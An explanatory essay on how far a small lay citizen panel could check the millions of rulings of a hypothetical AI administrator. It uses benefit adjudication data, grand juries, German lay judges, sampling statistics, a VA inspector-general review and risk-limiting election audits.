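# Limits of scale in citizen review of mass automated rulings

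## What would it mean for citizens to check an AI administrator?

Citizen review of automated rulings is a proposed safeguard for government by AI administrators, which does not yet exist. An AI administrator is an AI system that replaces officials in deciding individual cases, such as who receives a disability payment, keeps a licence or owes a fine. It must interpret and apply a fixed constitution or charter, called the founding text. A lay panel, a small group of citizens without legal training, would read some of the rulings and judge whether they follow that text.

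If an AI administrator issued 10 million rulings a year and a panel of twelve citizens read 1,200 of them, the panel would see about one ruling in 8,300 and would have to infer what the rest were like. Since no such administrator exists, the evidence on how much reviewers can infer from a sample comes from institutions that already make more decisions than anyone can check, especially the agencies that pay disability benefits.

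### Mass adjudication

Mass adjudication is the legal term for deciding very large numbers of individual claims under common rules. The usual example is the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits. A state agency makes the first decision on a disability claim. If it refuses the claim, the claimant can generally ask for a second look, called reconsideration, and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who takes evidence and decides for the agency. In 2018, about 1,500 of these judges disposed of more than 750,000 cases, or some 500 each, according to *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

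The number of hearings has since fallen. The Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, part of its 2027 budget request, reports that 395,000 were completed in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. Chronicle Legal, a private site that compiles the agency's public files, counts 1,106 judges for the same year and about 1,000 in the twelve months to July 2026. Most decisions come before the hearing stage, from state agencies, which completed 2.36 million first decisions and 605,000 reconsiderations in fiscal 2025.

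The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which compensates veterans for injuries and illnesses connected to their service, works on a similar scale. It processed three million compensation and pension claims in fiscal 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and 3.1 million the year after. The two agencies together made roughly 6.4 million decisions in fiscal 2025, so an administrator making 10 million a year would handle about one and a half times their combined total.

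The people who decide these cases work under time pressure. In 2013 Social Security capped its judges at 960 cases a year, which is still nearly four every working day. Ho and colleagues cite a 2008 survey by Congress's audit office in which 65 percent of asylum officers said they had too little time to decide cases thoroughly, and 82 percent of immigration judges named time as a difficulty. *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that 911,000 first claims and about 358,000 hearings were still waiting at Social Security on 30 September 2026. An agency in that position would understandably want a machine to decide more cases.

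### What agencies had automated by late 2026

The VA is a useful case because its officials have had to explain to Congress what their software does. Its Automated Decision Support tool gathers a veteran's records and compares them with the conditions in the rules. In an example that Government Executive (2026) quotes, senior benefits official Margarita Devlin said the tool can check whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, which can determine whether the law presumes a link between service and illness. The VA employee then sees that requirement marked as satisfied on a screen.

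FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House hearing in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI tools only support that person. VA's list of AI programs included a planned tool, Smart Ratings Recommendation, that would have proposed a disability rating for staff to approve, but a spokesman told The War Horse, a military news site, that VA had paused it indefinitely.

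The value of the employee's approval is disputed. Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, argued that the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 makes it harder to keep a human in the loop. Orifici's assurance covered only disability claims. The department's inspector general found 8,000 automated decisions or letters in VA's pension service that left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely.

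Elsewhere, the law sometimes lets software decide alone. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue decisions entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records across fortnights and demanded repayment when the result did not match what they had declared for each fortnight. Many demands went out without an official working through the case. In 2023, a royal commission concluded that the scheme had been unfair and illegal.

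These systems apply fixed rules, but an AI administrator would do something harder. In an exchange reproduced in Rep. Tom Barrett's *Barrett, VA Officials Discuss IT Modernization And Claim Processing in VA Subcommittee* (2026), Orifici distinguished automation from predictive and generative models. He used "automation" to mean following explicit, explainable steps, such as filling in a form from existing data. Predictive models make recommendations from patterns in past data, and generative models produce their own responses. Explicit steps alone cannot apply a charter that contains a phrase like "unable to work", because a person or machine has to decide what the phrase covers. The German statute bars machines from making such decisions, but making them would be the AI administrator's main job.

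### Appeal and sampled review

In an appeal, someone who loses asks a higher authority to look at their case again, and gets a new decision if the appeal succeeds. Sampled review means checking a selection of rulings in order to judge all of them. A lay panel that reads 1,200 rulings and finds 60 of them wrong has directly helped at most 60 people, but the finding matters because of what it implies about the millions of rulings the panel did not read.

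American constitutional law has room for both fair individual hearings and a standard of accuracy for the whole system. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing that person's interest, the government's interest and the risk that the procedure will wrongly take something away. Ho and colleagues argue that this risk is best understood as a property of the whole system, so that an agency owes the public tolerable accuracy across all its cases as well as a fair hearing in each.

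Appeals alone are a poor measure of that accuracy because claimants decide whether to appeal. Those who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to, and many who wrongly lose one lack a lawyer or the money to continue. Appeals can also do little to improve later decisions. By the early 2000s, Social Security knew that higher bodies kept sending cases back for much the same reasons, but its judges had not significantly changed what they did. There would also be many appeals. About 3.2 percent of VA decisions go to its appeal board, and the same share of 10 million rulings a year would be 320,000 cases, more than 250 times what the panel reads.

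Agencies have long reviewed samples of their own decisions. For more than 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, VA's internal appeal court, reviewed a random 5 percent of its original decisions, and Social Security has run sampling programmes since the mid-1970s. A 5 percent sample of the AI administrator's rulings would be half a million, far more than any panel of twelve could review.

### Slips, systematic errors and drift

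The errors a reviewer can find depend on how the rulings go wrong. For example, a founding text might say, "A person who is unable to work because of illness or injury shall receive support."

Scattered errors are ordinary slips. The administrator might misread a doctor's note, taking a lifting limit of 5 kilograms for 50, and refuse a warehouse worker with a ruined back, then read the same kind of note correctly in the next file. Human offices make such mistakes constantly. At the July hearing, Barrett described a veteran who claimed for 14 conditions on a form whose layout the software could not parse. The software correctly passed the form to an employee, who entered the first condition and left out the other 13.

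Systematic error is the same mistake repeated in every case of a certain kind. Suppose the administrator takes any paid work in the past three months as proof that a person can work. It would then refuse everyone who tried a job and collapsed after four days. If one claimant in 200 fits that description, the result is 50,000 wrong refusals a year, each with a tidy explanation. Robodebt's averaging was a real example, repeating the same error for people whose earnings varied during the year.

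Human judges misread rules too, and experienced ones develop shortcuts that can fall out of line with current policy. But one judge's misreading affects only that judge's cases, and comparison with colleagues can reveal it. Ho and colleagues mention two judges in one hearing office, with the same population of claimants, who granted 89 percent and 19 percent of claims. Such a gap doesn't prove error, since independent judgement produces some variation, but it shows a supervisor where to look. If one AI system decides every claim, there is no second judge to compare it with, and a misreading affects every claimant to whom it applies.

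Interpretive drift is a gradual change in how the same words are applied to the same facts. In its first year, the administrator takes "unable to work" to mean unable to hold the sort of steady job the claimant has done before, and the warehouse worker with the ruined back receives support. Two years later, the phrase means unable to hold any steady job, including one at a desk. By the fifth year, it means unable to do any paid task, even an hour at a time from home, and a worker with an identical file gets nothing, although nobody has amended the founding text. Each ruling resembles the ones from the month before, so a reader who sees only this month's rulings may find nothing odd in them.

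Unlike the other two, drift need not be a mistake. Work changes, and a reading that accounts for jobs done from home might be better. The objection is that nobody decided on the change, and that two people with the same injury received different answers under the same wording.

### How wrong is wrong?

Before a panel can count errors, it needs a standard of review, which sets how wrong a ruling must be to count as an error. Suppose the warehouse worker can sit for four hours a day, and the administrator refuses support. Under a strict standard, which lawyers call *de novo* ("afresh"), the panel members ask what they would have decided. Eight of the twelve would have granted the claim, so they record an error. Under a deferential standard, they ask whether a reasonable reader of the rule could have refused it. All twelve agree that one could, so they don't record an error. The same 1,200 rulings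 might yield 100 errors under the strict standard and 10 under the deferential one.

A strict standard of review catches more errors, but where reasonable people differ it replaces the decider's opinion with the reviewer's. With a lay panel, that would make twelve citizens the real interpreters of the founding text. A deferential standard avoids this but can miss slow drift, since every small step in a gradual change can look reasonable. Some agencies take a middle course and ask whether a court would overturn the decision, which ties the standard to an authority that the deciders already respect. Ho and colleagues think this is a sensible starting point but see a serious gap, because the test covers only outcomes, and a decider can reach the right result by bad reasoning that will produce wrong results in other cases. This gap matters more for a system that may apply the same reasoning to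 millions of files than for one judge.

An accuracy rate means little to anyone who does not know the standard behind it. Keller (2026), in *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors*, reports that VA put its claims accuracy for fiscal 2026 at 93.88 percent, but KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* cites a rising count of errors in the department's own appeals data. Even if the rate is correct, about 190,000 of 3.1 million claims contain an error. Reviewers can also loosen the standard without anyone noticing. Ho and colleagues describe an agency whose reviewers grew more lenient while the official standard stayed the same, and they warn that pressure to report better numbers encourages this. A panel monitoring the administrator for drift could become more lenient in the same way.

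### Why ask laypeople at all?

Ho and colleagues want anyone who reviews decisions to have significant experience of the field, the respect of the people under review, and independence. They see a trade-off between experience and independence, because reviewers from outside the deciding office are more independent but less expert. A lay panel is close to the extreme of that trade-off. Its members have no career in the agency and no colleagues to protect, and if they serve for a short time they avoid the groupthink that can develop among long-serving reviewers. They also bring an ordinary reader's understanding of the text, which experts may have lost. A founding text addresses everyone it governs, and if "unable to work" no longer means what a nurse or a bricklayer would mean by it, specialists who apply the phrase every day could be the last to notice. Without lay readers, the only people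 checking the administrator would be those who had learned to read the text professionally, perhaps from the administrator's own rulings. But citizens with no training may miss a misread scan or a regulation that the ruling ignored, may side with a sympathetic claimant against the rule, and may find that the engineers and lawyers who run the system dismiss their reports. Experts would catch much of what laypeople miss in the evidence, so the argument for citizens is strongest on the meaning of ordinary words and weakest on the contents of the file, and many rulings depend on both.

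## How many rulings can a citizen panel read?

A lay panel can only judge the rulings it has time to read. Suppose its twelve members sit together, spend an hour on each ruling and read six a day. In a year of 200 sitting days, they read 1,200. The AI administrator issues 10 million rulings a year, so reading them all would take about 8,300 such panels, or 100,000 people working full time.

The total assumes that all twelve members spend an hour on each ruling, and changing either assumption changes it a good deal. At ten minutes per ruling the panel would read 7,200 a year, and at a full six-hour day per ruling it would read 200. Splitting the panel into four groups of three that read different rulings would quadruple the total, but each ruling would have fewer readers to catch a mistake or temper one member's strong opinion.

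| Time per ruling | Rulings a year, twelve reading together | People needed for all 10 million | Rulings a year, in four groups of three | People needed for all 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 7,200 | about 16,700 | 28,800 | about 4,200 |
| One hour | 1,200 | 100,000 | 4,800 | 25,000 |
| One day | 200 | 600,000 | 800 | 150,000 |

Even the quickest of these arrangements covers only one ruling in about 350.

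### What fits into an hour

The workloads of Social Security judges give some idea of how long a professional takes to decide a benefit claim. In a year of 250 eight-hour days, a judge at the agency's cap of 960 cases has about two hours for each. Actual workloads are now lighter, at about 357 completed hearings per judge in fiscal 2025, or roughly five and a half hours per case. That time includes holding the hearing and deciding the claim, which a reviewer does not have to repeat. But the reviewer still has to read the evidence to check whether the ruling fits it.

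A disability file contains years of medical notes and can run to hundreds of pages. If a file has 300 pages and each panel member reads a page a minute, reading it takes five hours, and the ruling takes a full day with discussion. A panel of 12 could instead divide the file, at 25 pages each, and finish reading and discussing it within an hour, but nobody would have read the whole file. If a doctor gave a lifting limit of 5 kilograms on page 40 and a clerk copied it as 50 on page 210, the two pages might go to different members, who could then miss the error.

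In an hour, a panel could probably read a ruling, its stated reasons and a handful of documents that those reasons are based on. It could then decide whether the administrator had used "unable to work" in its ordinary sense, but it could not reliably find a note that the administrator had overlooked. Software might shorten the reading by summarising the file, though the panel would then depend on the summary.

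### Federal grand juries

In the United States, citizens already screen large numbers of official decisions. A federal grand jury is a group of 16 to 23 people who decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. Jurors meet in secret and typically hear only from prosecutors and witnesses, according to Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries* (2026). They need only find probable cause, a much lower bar than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for conviction. An indictment, the formal charge, needs twelve votes, so if 20 jurors are present, nine would have to withhold their votes to block one.

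Federal grand juries work quickly. In the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–National Grand Juror Service*, 695 grand juries held 6,350 sessions of about four hours each and indicted 53,717 defendants. They indicted 8.5 defendants a session, or one every 28.5 minutes. This average is only a rough guide to the time a decision takes. A case can have several defendants, so the time per case is longer, but juries also spend part of their sessions on investigations, which leaves less time for deciding charges. In 1988 there were about 1.6 defendants per case, according to figures in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Grand jury and grand juror utilization in U.S. District Courts*. At that ratio, a case in 2025 would have taken about 47 minutes. Grand juries were much slower in 1988, taking about 90 minutes per defendant.

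Grand jurors also serve for far less time than the imagined panel. The average jury sat for about 37 hours in fiscal 2025, compared with 1,200 hours in the example. If panel members served on similar terms, reading 1,200 rulings would take 33 panels, or nearly 400 people. Pew puts the number of Americans on federal grand juries at around 126,000 in fiscal 2024, but it counts jurors again at every session. That year's 736 juries had at most 23 members each, or at most about 17,000 people in total.

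Grand juries very rarely refuse to indict. In fiscal 2016, the last year with an official count, they refused to indict six people and indicted 55,227, or about one refusal for every 9,200 indictments, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures cited by Pew. From fiscal 2007 to 2016, refusals averaged 15 a year. The highest number was 23, in 2007, when federal authorities began 68,413 criminal cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026). The government no longer publishes the count.

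The public knows about 2025 and 2026 mostly from news reports. The Star-Telegram reported that a Washington grand jury refused in September 2025 to charge a woman over online threats against President Trump. On 10 February 2026 another grand jury refused to indict six Democratic lawmakers who had made a video telling soldiers to disobey illegal orders. John E. Jones III, a former federal judge, discussed the case in an interview with the news site The Conversation, which appears in Salon's *Unprecedented* (2026). By the end of August 2026, the tally since January 2025 in Just Security's *Zero Evidence*, a survey of failed federal investigations and prosecutions, was at least 18. More followed in October. The New York Sun's *Defiant Grand Juries Emerge as Zones of Resistance* reported a refusal to indict the former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand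 jury rejects another indictment* (2026), citing The New York Times, described a refusal on 30 October to indict a person whom prosecutors accused of voting in two places.

Eighteen refusals in about 19 months is roughly 11 a year. That is below the old official average, but the old count came from government records and the new one includes only refusals that became public, so the lower rate does not show that refusals have fallen. The *Case Tracker* of NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, describes the reporting as opaque and inconsistent. Just Security compares its 18 with the six of 2016, but 2016 was a low year, so the comparison makes the rise look more certain than it is. Better numbers may come from federal courts in Washington and northern Illinois, which now require prosecutors to notify a judge of every refusal.

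### Lay judges in Germany's social courts

German social courts hear disputes over pensions, health insurance, unemployment pay and disability benefits, so their cases resemble the ones an AI administrator would decide. In the lower court, one professional judge sits with two lay judges, and all three have an equal vote. Unions, employers' associations, insurers, local authorities and other bodies nominate the lay judges (Höland and Buchwald 2018, *Ehrenamtliche Richterinnen und Richter in der Arbeitsgerichtsbarkeit und in der Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*). Under the law, lay judges are chosen for their experience of working life or the welfare system, and they serve five-year terms. They are therefore less of a cross-section of the public than grand jurors.

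North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, had 3,947 of these lay judges at the end of 2023 (Justiz NRW, *Ehrenamtliche Richterinnen und Richter Schöffinen und Schöffen*, 2025). Its eight social courts received about 65,560 new proceedings in 2024 (news agency epd, *Klageverfahren bei NRW-Sozialgerichten leicht rückläufig*, 2025). Most proceedings never reach a ruling. In the state of Hesse, only 23 percent of suits ended in a court decision in 2024, according to its social courts (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2025). In Saxony, claimants withdrew 5,972 suits and the courts ruled on 3,551, according to the state press service, Medienservice Sachsen.

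Some of those rulings come from a professional judge alone, without a hearing. These figures don't separate them out, so they allow only a rough upper limit on the number of rulings per lay judge. If North Rhine-Westphalia's courts ruled on the same share of proceedings as Hesse's, they would issue about 15,000 rulings a year. With two lay judges on each ruling, each lay judge would take part in at most seven or eight, compared with the 1,200 that each member of the imagined panel would read.

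Höland and Buchwald surveyed lay judges in Berlin and Baden-Württemberg and found that those in the social courts sat on three or four days a year on average. Reading the administrator's 10 million rulings would take about 100,000 people sitting for 200 days each. Germany has about that many lay judges across all its courts.

Even with so few cases, most lay judges do not study the file. In the survey, 88 percent said the presiding judge briefed them before the hearing, while 20 percent read the file on the day and 8 percent read it earlier. Among those who wanted reforms, 27 percent asked to see the files the day before. Still, 63 percent thought lay judges had a fairly large or strong influence on the hearing and the decision, though this is their own assessment, and only 56 percent of the social-court judges the researchers contacted replied. A lay panel with 1,200 rulings to read would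 have even more reason to rely on a summary, and the most readily available one would be the administrator's own explanation.

### Why do grand juries refuse so rarely?

If a lay panel read 1,200 rulings and objected to one, the public could not tell from that number whether the administrator was accurate or the panel was ineffective. Grand juries raise the same problem. They rarely refuse to indict, and there are at least three plausible reasons why.

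Hurried review is an obvious possible explanation for why grand juries rarely refuse to indict, because the time they spend per defendant has fallen by about two thirds since 1988. But probable cause is a low bar, and Jones told The Conversation that prosecutors typically present only as much evidence as they need to meet it. A simple case may not need more than half an hour. Nobody can check whether refusals became rarer as juries sped up, because there is no official count of refusals for recent years.

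The presentation is also one-sided. No defence lawyer attends, the prosecutor chooses the evidence, and suspects almost never testify because they might incriminate themselves. Jones could not recall a single refusal in almost 20 years as a judge. In German social courts, by contrast, both sides can put their case. Claimants won wholly or partly in 22 percent of the suits that ended in a ruling in Hesse, and in about 23 percent in Saxony. Hearing both sides probably explains only part of the gap, since claimants choose which decisions to challenge and a professional judge leads the court. Still, a lay panel that read only the administrator's explanations would be in much the same position as a grand jury.

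Prosecutors may also bring grand juries mostly sound cases. According to Mondaq's *Grand Juries*, a law firm's commentary, US attorneys declined to prosecute about 22 to 26 percent of the matters referred to them in fiscal 2020 to 2023, which removed many weak cases before any juror saw them. Chapman's *Blanche brushing off bungled plan to indict Dems outrages ex-prosecutor* quotes Joyce Vance, a former federal prosecutor, as saying that no grand jury ever refused her an indictment, because "I decide what cases to take in."

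The recent refusals are a rough test of this explanation. The basic procedure did not change, and the average time per defendant stayed between about 28 and 32 minutes from fiscal 2021 to 2025. The law firm argues that the cases changed because the Justice Department bypassed its usual internal review in politically sensitive matters, and that jurors then rejected charges career prosecutors would have dropped. If so, grand jurors could have refused all along but seldom had good reason to.

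I would not put much weight on the test alone, and government lawyers dispute the premise. Attorney General Todd Blanche said, in the interview that Chapman reports, that refusals happen regularly in any administration. At 15 a year across more than 90 federal districts, an average district would see one about every six years, which is consistent with both his claim and Vance's record. The cluster in Washington is harder to explain that way. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney there, blamed "a politicized jury" for the refusal in the threats case. But grand juries in Norfolk and Alexandria, Virginia, refused too, according to Mondaq's commentary, so the politics of Washington jurors cannot be the whole explanation. Jurors in famous cases may also have heard the other side from the news. Selection has the best support of the three explanations, but outsiders can't rule out the others because the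 proceedings are secret. A lay panel that received only carefully chosen rulings might also approve nearly all of them, however bad the ones it never saw were.

### Reading everything and reading a sample

If all federal grand juries gave up their cases and read the administrator's rulings at their usual pace, they would finish about 53,700 a year, or one in 186. Reading all 10 million would take about 1,400 people working full time, if each ruling got one reader and ten minutes. Those readers would in effect be clerks in a government department. They would not discuss rulings with one another, and ten minutes would barely be enough to read the administrator's explanation, let alone the file.

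A panel of twelve can therefore read only a sample. An error that affected one claimant in 200 would appear about six times in 1,200 rulings drawn at random from 10 million, so even a small sample can reveal a common mistake.

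## How much can a small random sample prove?

If a mistake affected one claimant in 200, a panel that read 1,200 rulings a year would read an average of six faulty ones. It might read three in one year and nine in another, but the chance of reading none in a year is only about one in 400. These figures depend on a random draw, in which every ruling in the docket (the full list of decided cases) has the same chance of selection. A random draw also lets the panel work out how far its findings may be from the truth. The panel can measure a common kind of error well, however many rulings the AI administrator issues, but it will probably never see a rare one.

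### Margin of error

Suppose the panel reads 1,200 random rulings and finds 60 of them wrong, or 5 percent. A second draw of 1,200 would give a slightly different figure. The margin of error measures how far such figures usually fall from the true rate. For an error rate p found in n readings, the standard formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The factor of 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. With p = 0.05 and n = 1,200, the margin is 0.0123, or about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 3.8 and 6.2 percent.

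The formula does not include the size of the docket. Each reading has a 5 percent chance of turning up an error, whether the docket holds 5,000 wrong rulings among 100,000 or 500,000 among 10 million. Size matters only because the panel never reads the same ruling twice, so each reading leaves slightly fewer to draw from. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the margin by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the number of rulings in the docket. For 100,000 rulings the correction lowers the margin from 1.233 points to 1.226, and for 10 million it makes no visible difference. The correction matters only when the panel reads a large share of the docket. If there were 2,400 rulings and the panel read half of them, the margin would fall to about 0.9 points.

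The margin of error shrinks slowly as panels read more rulings, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number read. Four panels reading 4,800 rulings in total would halve the margin to 0.6 points, and cutting it to 0.1 points would take about 180,000 readings, the work of some 150 panels.

A small margin of error in the rate can still cover a lot of people. A margin of 1.2 points is about 1,200 rulings in a docket of 100,000 and more than 120,000 in a docket of 10 million. In the larger docket, the panel could say that between 380,000 and 620,000 rulings were wrong that year, but it could identify only the 60 wrong rulings it had read.

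Officials sometimes judge a sample by the share of cases it covers. The news article *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) describes a dispute over how VA staff had handled claims for scars. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found at least one error in an estimated 17,900 of 47,300 decisions, or 38 percent. VA objected that the reviewers had read only 130 decisions, 0.27 percent of the total. If those 130 were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, and it would still be about 8 points if VA had made 4.7 million such decisions. VA could fairly complain that 130 decisions are few, but the share of the total they represent barely affects the precision. The citizen panel would read a far smaller share, about 0.012 percent, and get a much more precise answer.

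### Errors too rare to appear

The margin of error describes how well a panel can measure the errors it finds, but the chance of finding a particular kind of error at all is a separate calculation. If that kind of error occurs in a fraction p of rulings, one random reading misses it with probability 1 − p, and n readings all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

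| How often the error occurs | People affected a year | Chance that 1,200 readings include at least one | Readings needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 50,000 | 99.8 percent | about 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 70 percent | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 11 percent | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 percent | about 300,000 |

Suppose the administrator confuses the day and the month on medical records from one foreign country, and therefore refuses support to 100 people a year who used to live there. The mistake is systematic and easy to fix once someone notices it, but the panel would draw one of these refusals only once every 83 years on average. Its annual figures would be accurate but show nothing unusual.

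Even finding one example of a mistake may not be enough to show that it is systematic, because a single example looks much like an isolated slip. If a mistake affects one ruling in 1,000, the panel has a 70 percent chance of reading at least one example but only a 34 percent chance of reading two or more. These figures assume that members recognise every error they read. If they missed half, the 70 percent chance would fall to about 45 percent.

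A panel that reads 1,200 randomly chosen rulings and finds no errors can't conclude that the error rate is zero. By the rule of three, if n random readings contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n readings are free of errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 1,200 readings the limit is 0.25 percent, which could mean as many as 25,000 wrong rulings a year out of 10 million.

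### Dividing the sample

A single national error rate would not show where the mistakes were, so the panel would probably want separate figures for each region and each clause of the founding text. Each figure would come from only part of the 1,200 readings. With 12 regions and 100 readings in each, the margin of error on a 5 percent error rate grows from 1.2 points to 4.3. A region with five errors in its 100 rulings might have a true rate of 1 percent or 9 percent, and the formula for the margin is less accurate with so few errors. Dividing the readings again among ten clauses leaves ten for each combination of region and clause. If 5 percent of those rulings were wrong, the panel would have a 60 percent chance of finding no errors among its ten.

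Comparisons between regions can also mislead. Suppose the administrator errs in exactly 5 percent of rulings in each of the 12 regions. There is still a better than even chance that at least one region will show nine or more errors in its 100 readings, nearly twice the true rate. A newspaper that ranked the regions would then blame the last one for a result that was due to chance.

Clauses that few claimants rely on are the hardest to check. If one ruling in 100 depends on a clause about carers, the panel would read about 12 of them a year. The administrator could decide a fifth of all such cases wrongly, harming 20,000 people, and the overall error rate would rise by only 0.2 points, well within the sample's margin of error. The panel could read more of these rulings and give each one less weight in the total, but it would have less time for everything else.

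### A defect in every letter

Other defects are so common that almost any sample would contain them. One example is the roughly 8,000 faulty automated decisions and letters in VA's pension service. They came from software that decides claims by veterans' survivors, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The benefit is a monthly payment to the spouse, children or parents of a veteran whose death resulted from military service. Since May 2020, VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service has used the software to scan documents such as the death certificate, extract data and apply fixed rules. If a claim meets all the rules, the software can grant it, authorise the payment and write to the family without human involvement, while staff handle the other claims.

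The investigators listed 8,488 claims that the software had granted between September 2023 and August 2024. Early tests had suggested that mistakes were more common where high blood pressure contributed to the death, so the investigators drew 80 of those claims and 80 of the others, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven draw. They compared each decision with the law and with VA's own manual. All 160 decisions broke the rules on listing evidence, and most named only the death certificate. In 145 cases, the notice to the family left out findings in the family's favour, which later decision-makers generally have to accept.

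The office set aside cases outside the review's scope and estimated that 8,119 relevant decisions remained, at least 7,969 of them with the evidence defect. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer. If all 160 decisions read are defective, about 3/160, or 1.9 percent, of the relevant decisions could still be sound, which leaves about 7,967 defective ones.

The same 160 decisions gave a much less precise estimate of wrong payments. Nine of them led to wrong payments, and from these the office estimated a total of 418, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 124 to 713. That is an error rate of about 5 percent, with a plausible range of 1.5 to almost 9 percent. The office therefore claimed only that at least 2 percent of the decisions had caused wrong payments. The sample also contained only grants, so it could not show whether anyone had wrongly lost a benefit.

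Reading any one of the letters, rather than 160, would have been enough to notice the missing evidence. VA's own reviewers regularly checked automated decisions, but their checklist covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and granted the right claims, not whether the notice contained everything the law requires. A VA analyst had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, the month before the service began phasing in the software. The service closed the report that month without acting on it, reasoning that the application would appear in the letter and the death certificate in the decision. When the investigators read 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

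VA agreed to revise its checklist for automated decisions but defended keeping it different from the one for staff decisions. It said the staff checklist is designed to find "human variance" that rule-based software does not have. Software does make fewer scattered errors, but a defect that appears in every letter produces no variation, so a reviewer who looks only for odd cases will miss it. A lay panel reading the administrator's rulings would need to start by asking what the founding text requires every ruling to contain.

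### Checking voting machines by hand

Election officials in the United States use small random samples to check a machine's output. In a risk-limiting audit, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand and compare them with the machine count. They keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. The Colorado Secretary of State set it at 3 percent in 2025, and Georgia uses 5 percent. Movement Advancement Project (2026), a research group, counts 16 states that conduct, test or allow these audits.

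Texas had run pilots for years before it began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026. The audited contests included the US Senate race between James Talarico and Ken Paxton. Talarico won by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). The AI administrator would issue about as many rulings in a year as there were ballots in that race.

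An audit needs a paper record that does not depend on the machine's count. Most Colorado voters mark a paper ballot by hand, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*. Georgia's voters choose on a touch screen, which prints a ballot with a readable list of their choices and a QR code. The scanner counts the QR code, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). CTVotersCount, an advocacy group, argues that such printed ballots are not a trustworthy record of what voters wanted. If a screen printed the wrong name and the voter did not notice, the list and the code would agree and the audit would find nothing wrong.

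Officials also need a complete list of the ballots, so that each one has a chance of selection. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *2026 Primary Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2026), each county prepares a ballot manifest, a spreadsheet of how many ballots it counted and how it stores them. Counties upload the manifest and each candidate's total in every batch to open-source audit software. Colorado publishes its manifests with hashes of the files, short codes that would change if anyone altered the contents. An AI administrator's rulings would need a similar list, kept by someone else, because an administrator that controlled the list could omit the rulings most likely to reflect badly on it.

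The ballots are chosen in public. *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026) describes how ten state employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce a random 20-digit number for the November 2026 election. Software uses the number to pick the batches. Anyone who has the number, the list and the software's method can repeat the selection, and nobody can know in advance which ballots it will include. Texas rolled 20 such dice. In Georgia's May audit, 20 participants each rolled one (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026).

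County officials then count by hand. In Pennsylvania they tally whole batches and compare them with the machine totals, while some other audits compare individual ballots with the machine's record of each. If the sample supports the result strongly enough, the audit stops. Otherwise officials draw more ballots, and in Texas a full hand recount may follow (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Colorado can hold as many rounds as it needs or order a full recount (The Colorado Sun, 2026). The statistical test has to allow for these repeated rounds, because otherwise officials could keep drawing until a lucky run of ballots appeared to confirm a false result.

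### How many ballots is enough?

The number of ballots an audit has to check depends mainly on how close the race was. One misread ballot can change the gap between two candidates by at most two votes, so machines would have had to misread at least 600,000 Texas ballots, or 6 percent, to give Talarico a false win. By the detection formula, officials would then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misread ballot in a random sample of about 50, provided they could compare each paper ballot with the machine's reading of it. Real audits need larger samples, partly because they have to allow for harmless mismatches.

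Close races need far larger samples. About 1.119 million people voted in Kansas in November 2026, and Pat Proctor won the race for secretary of state by 5,600 votes, according to KMUW's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026). About 2,800 misread ballots, one in 400, could have produced that lead. The same simple calculation calls for about 1,200 random ballots, which matches the citizen panel's yearly reading. This is only an illustration, because Kansas used a different kind of audit for its close races.

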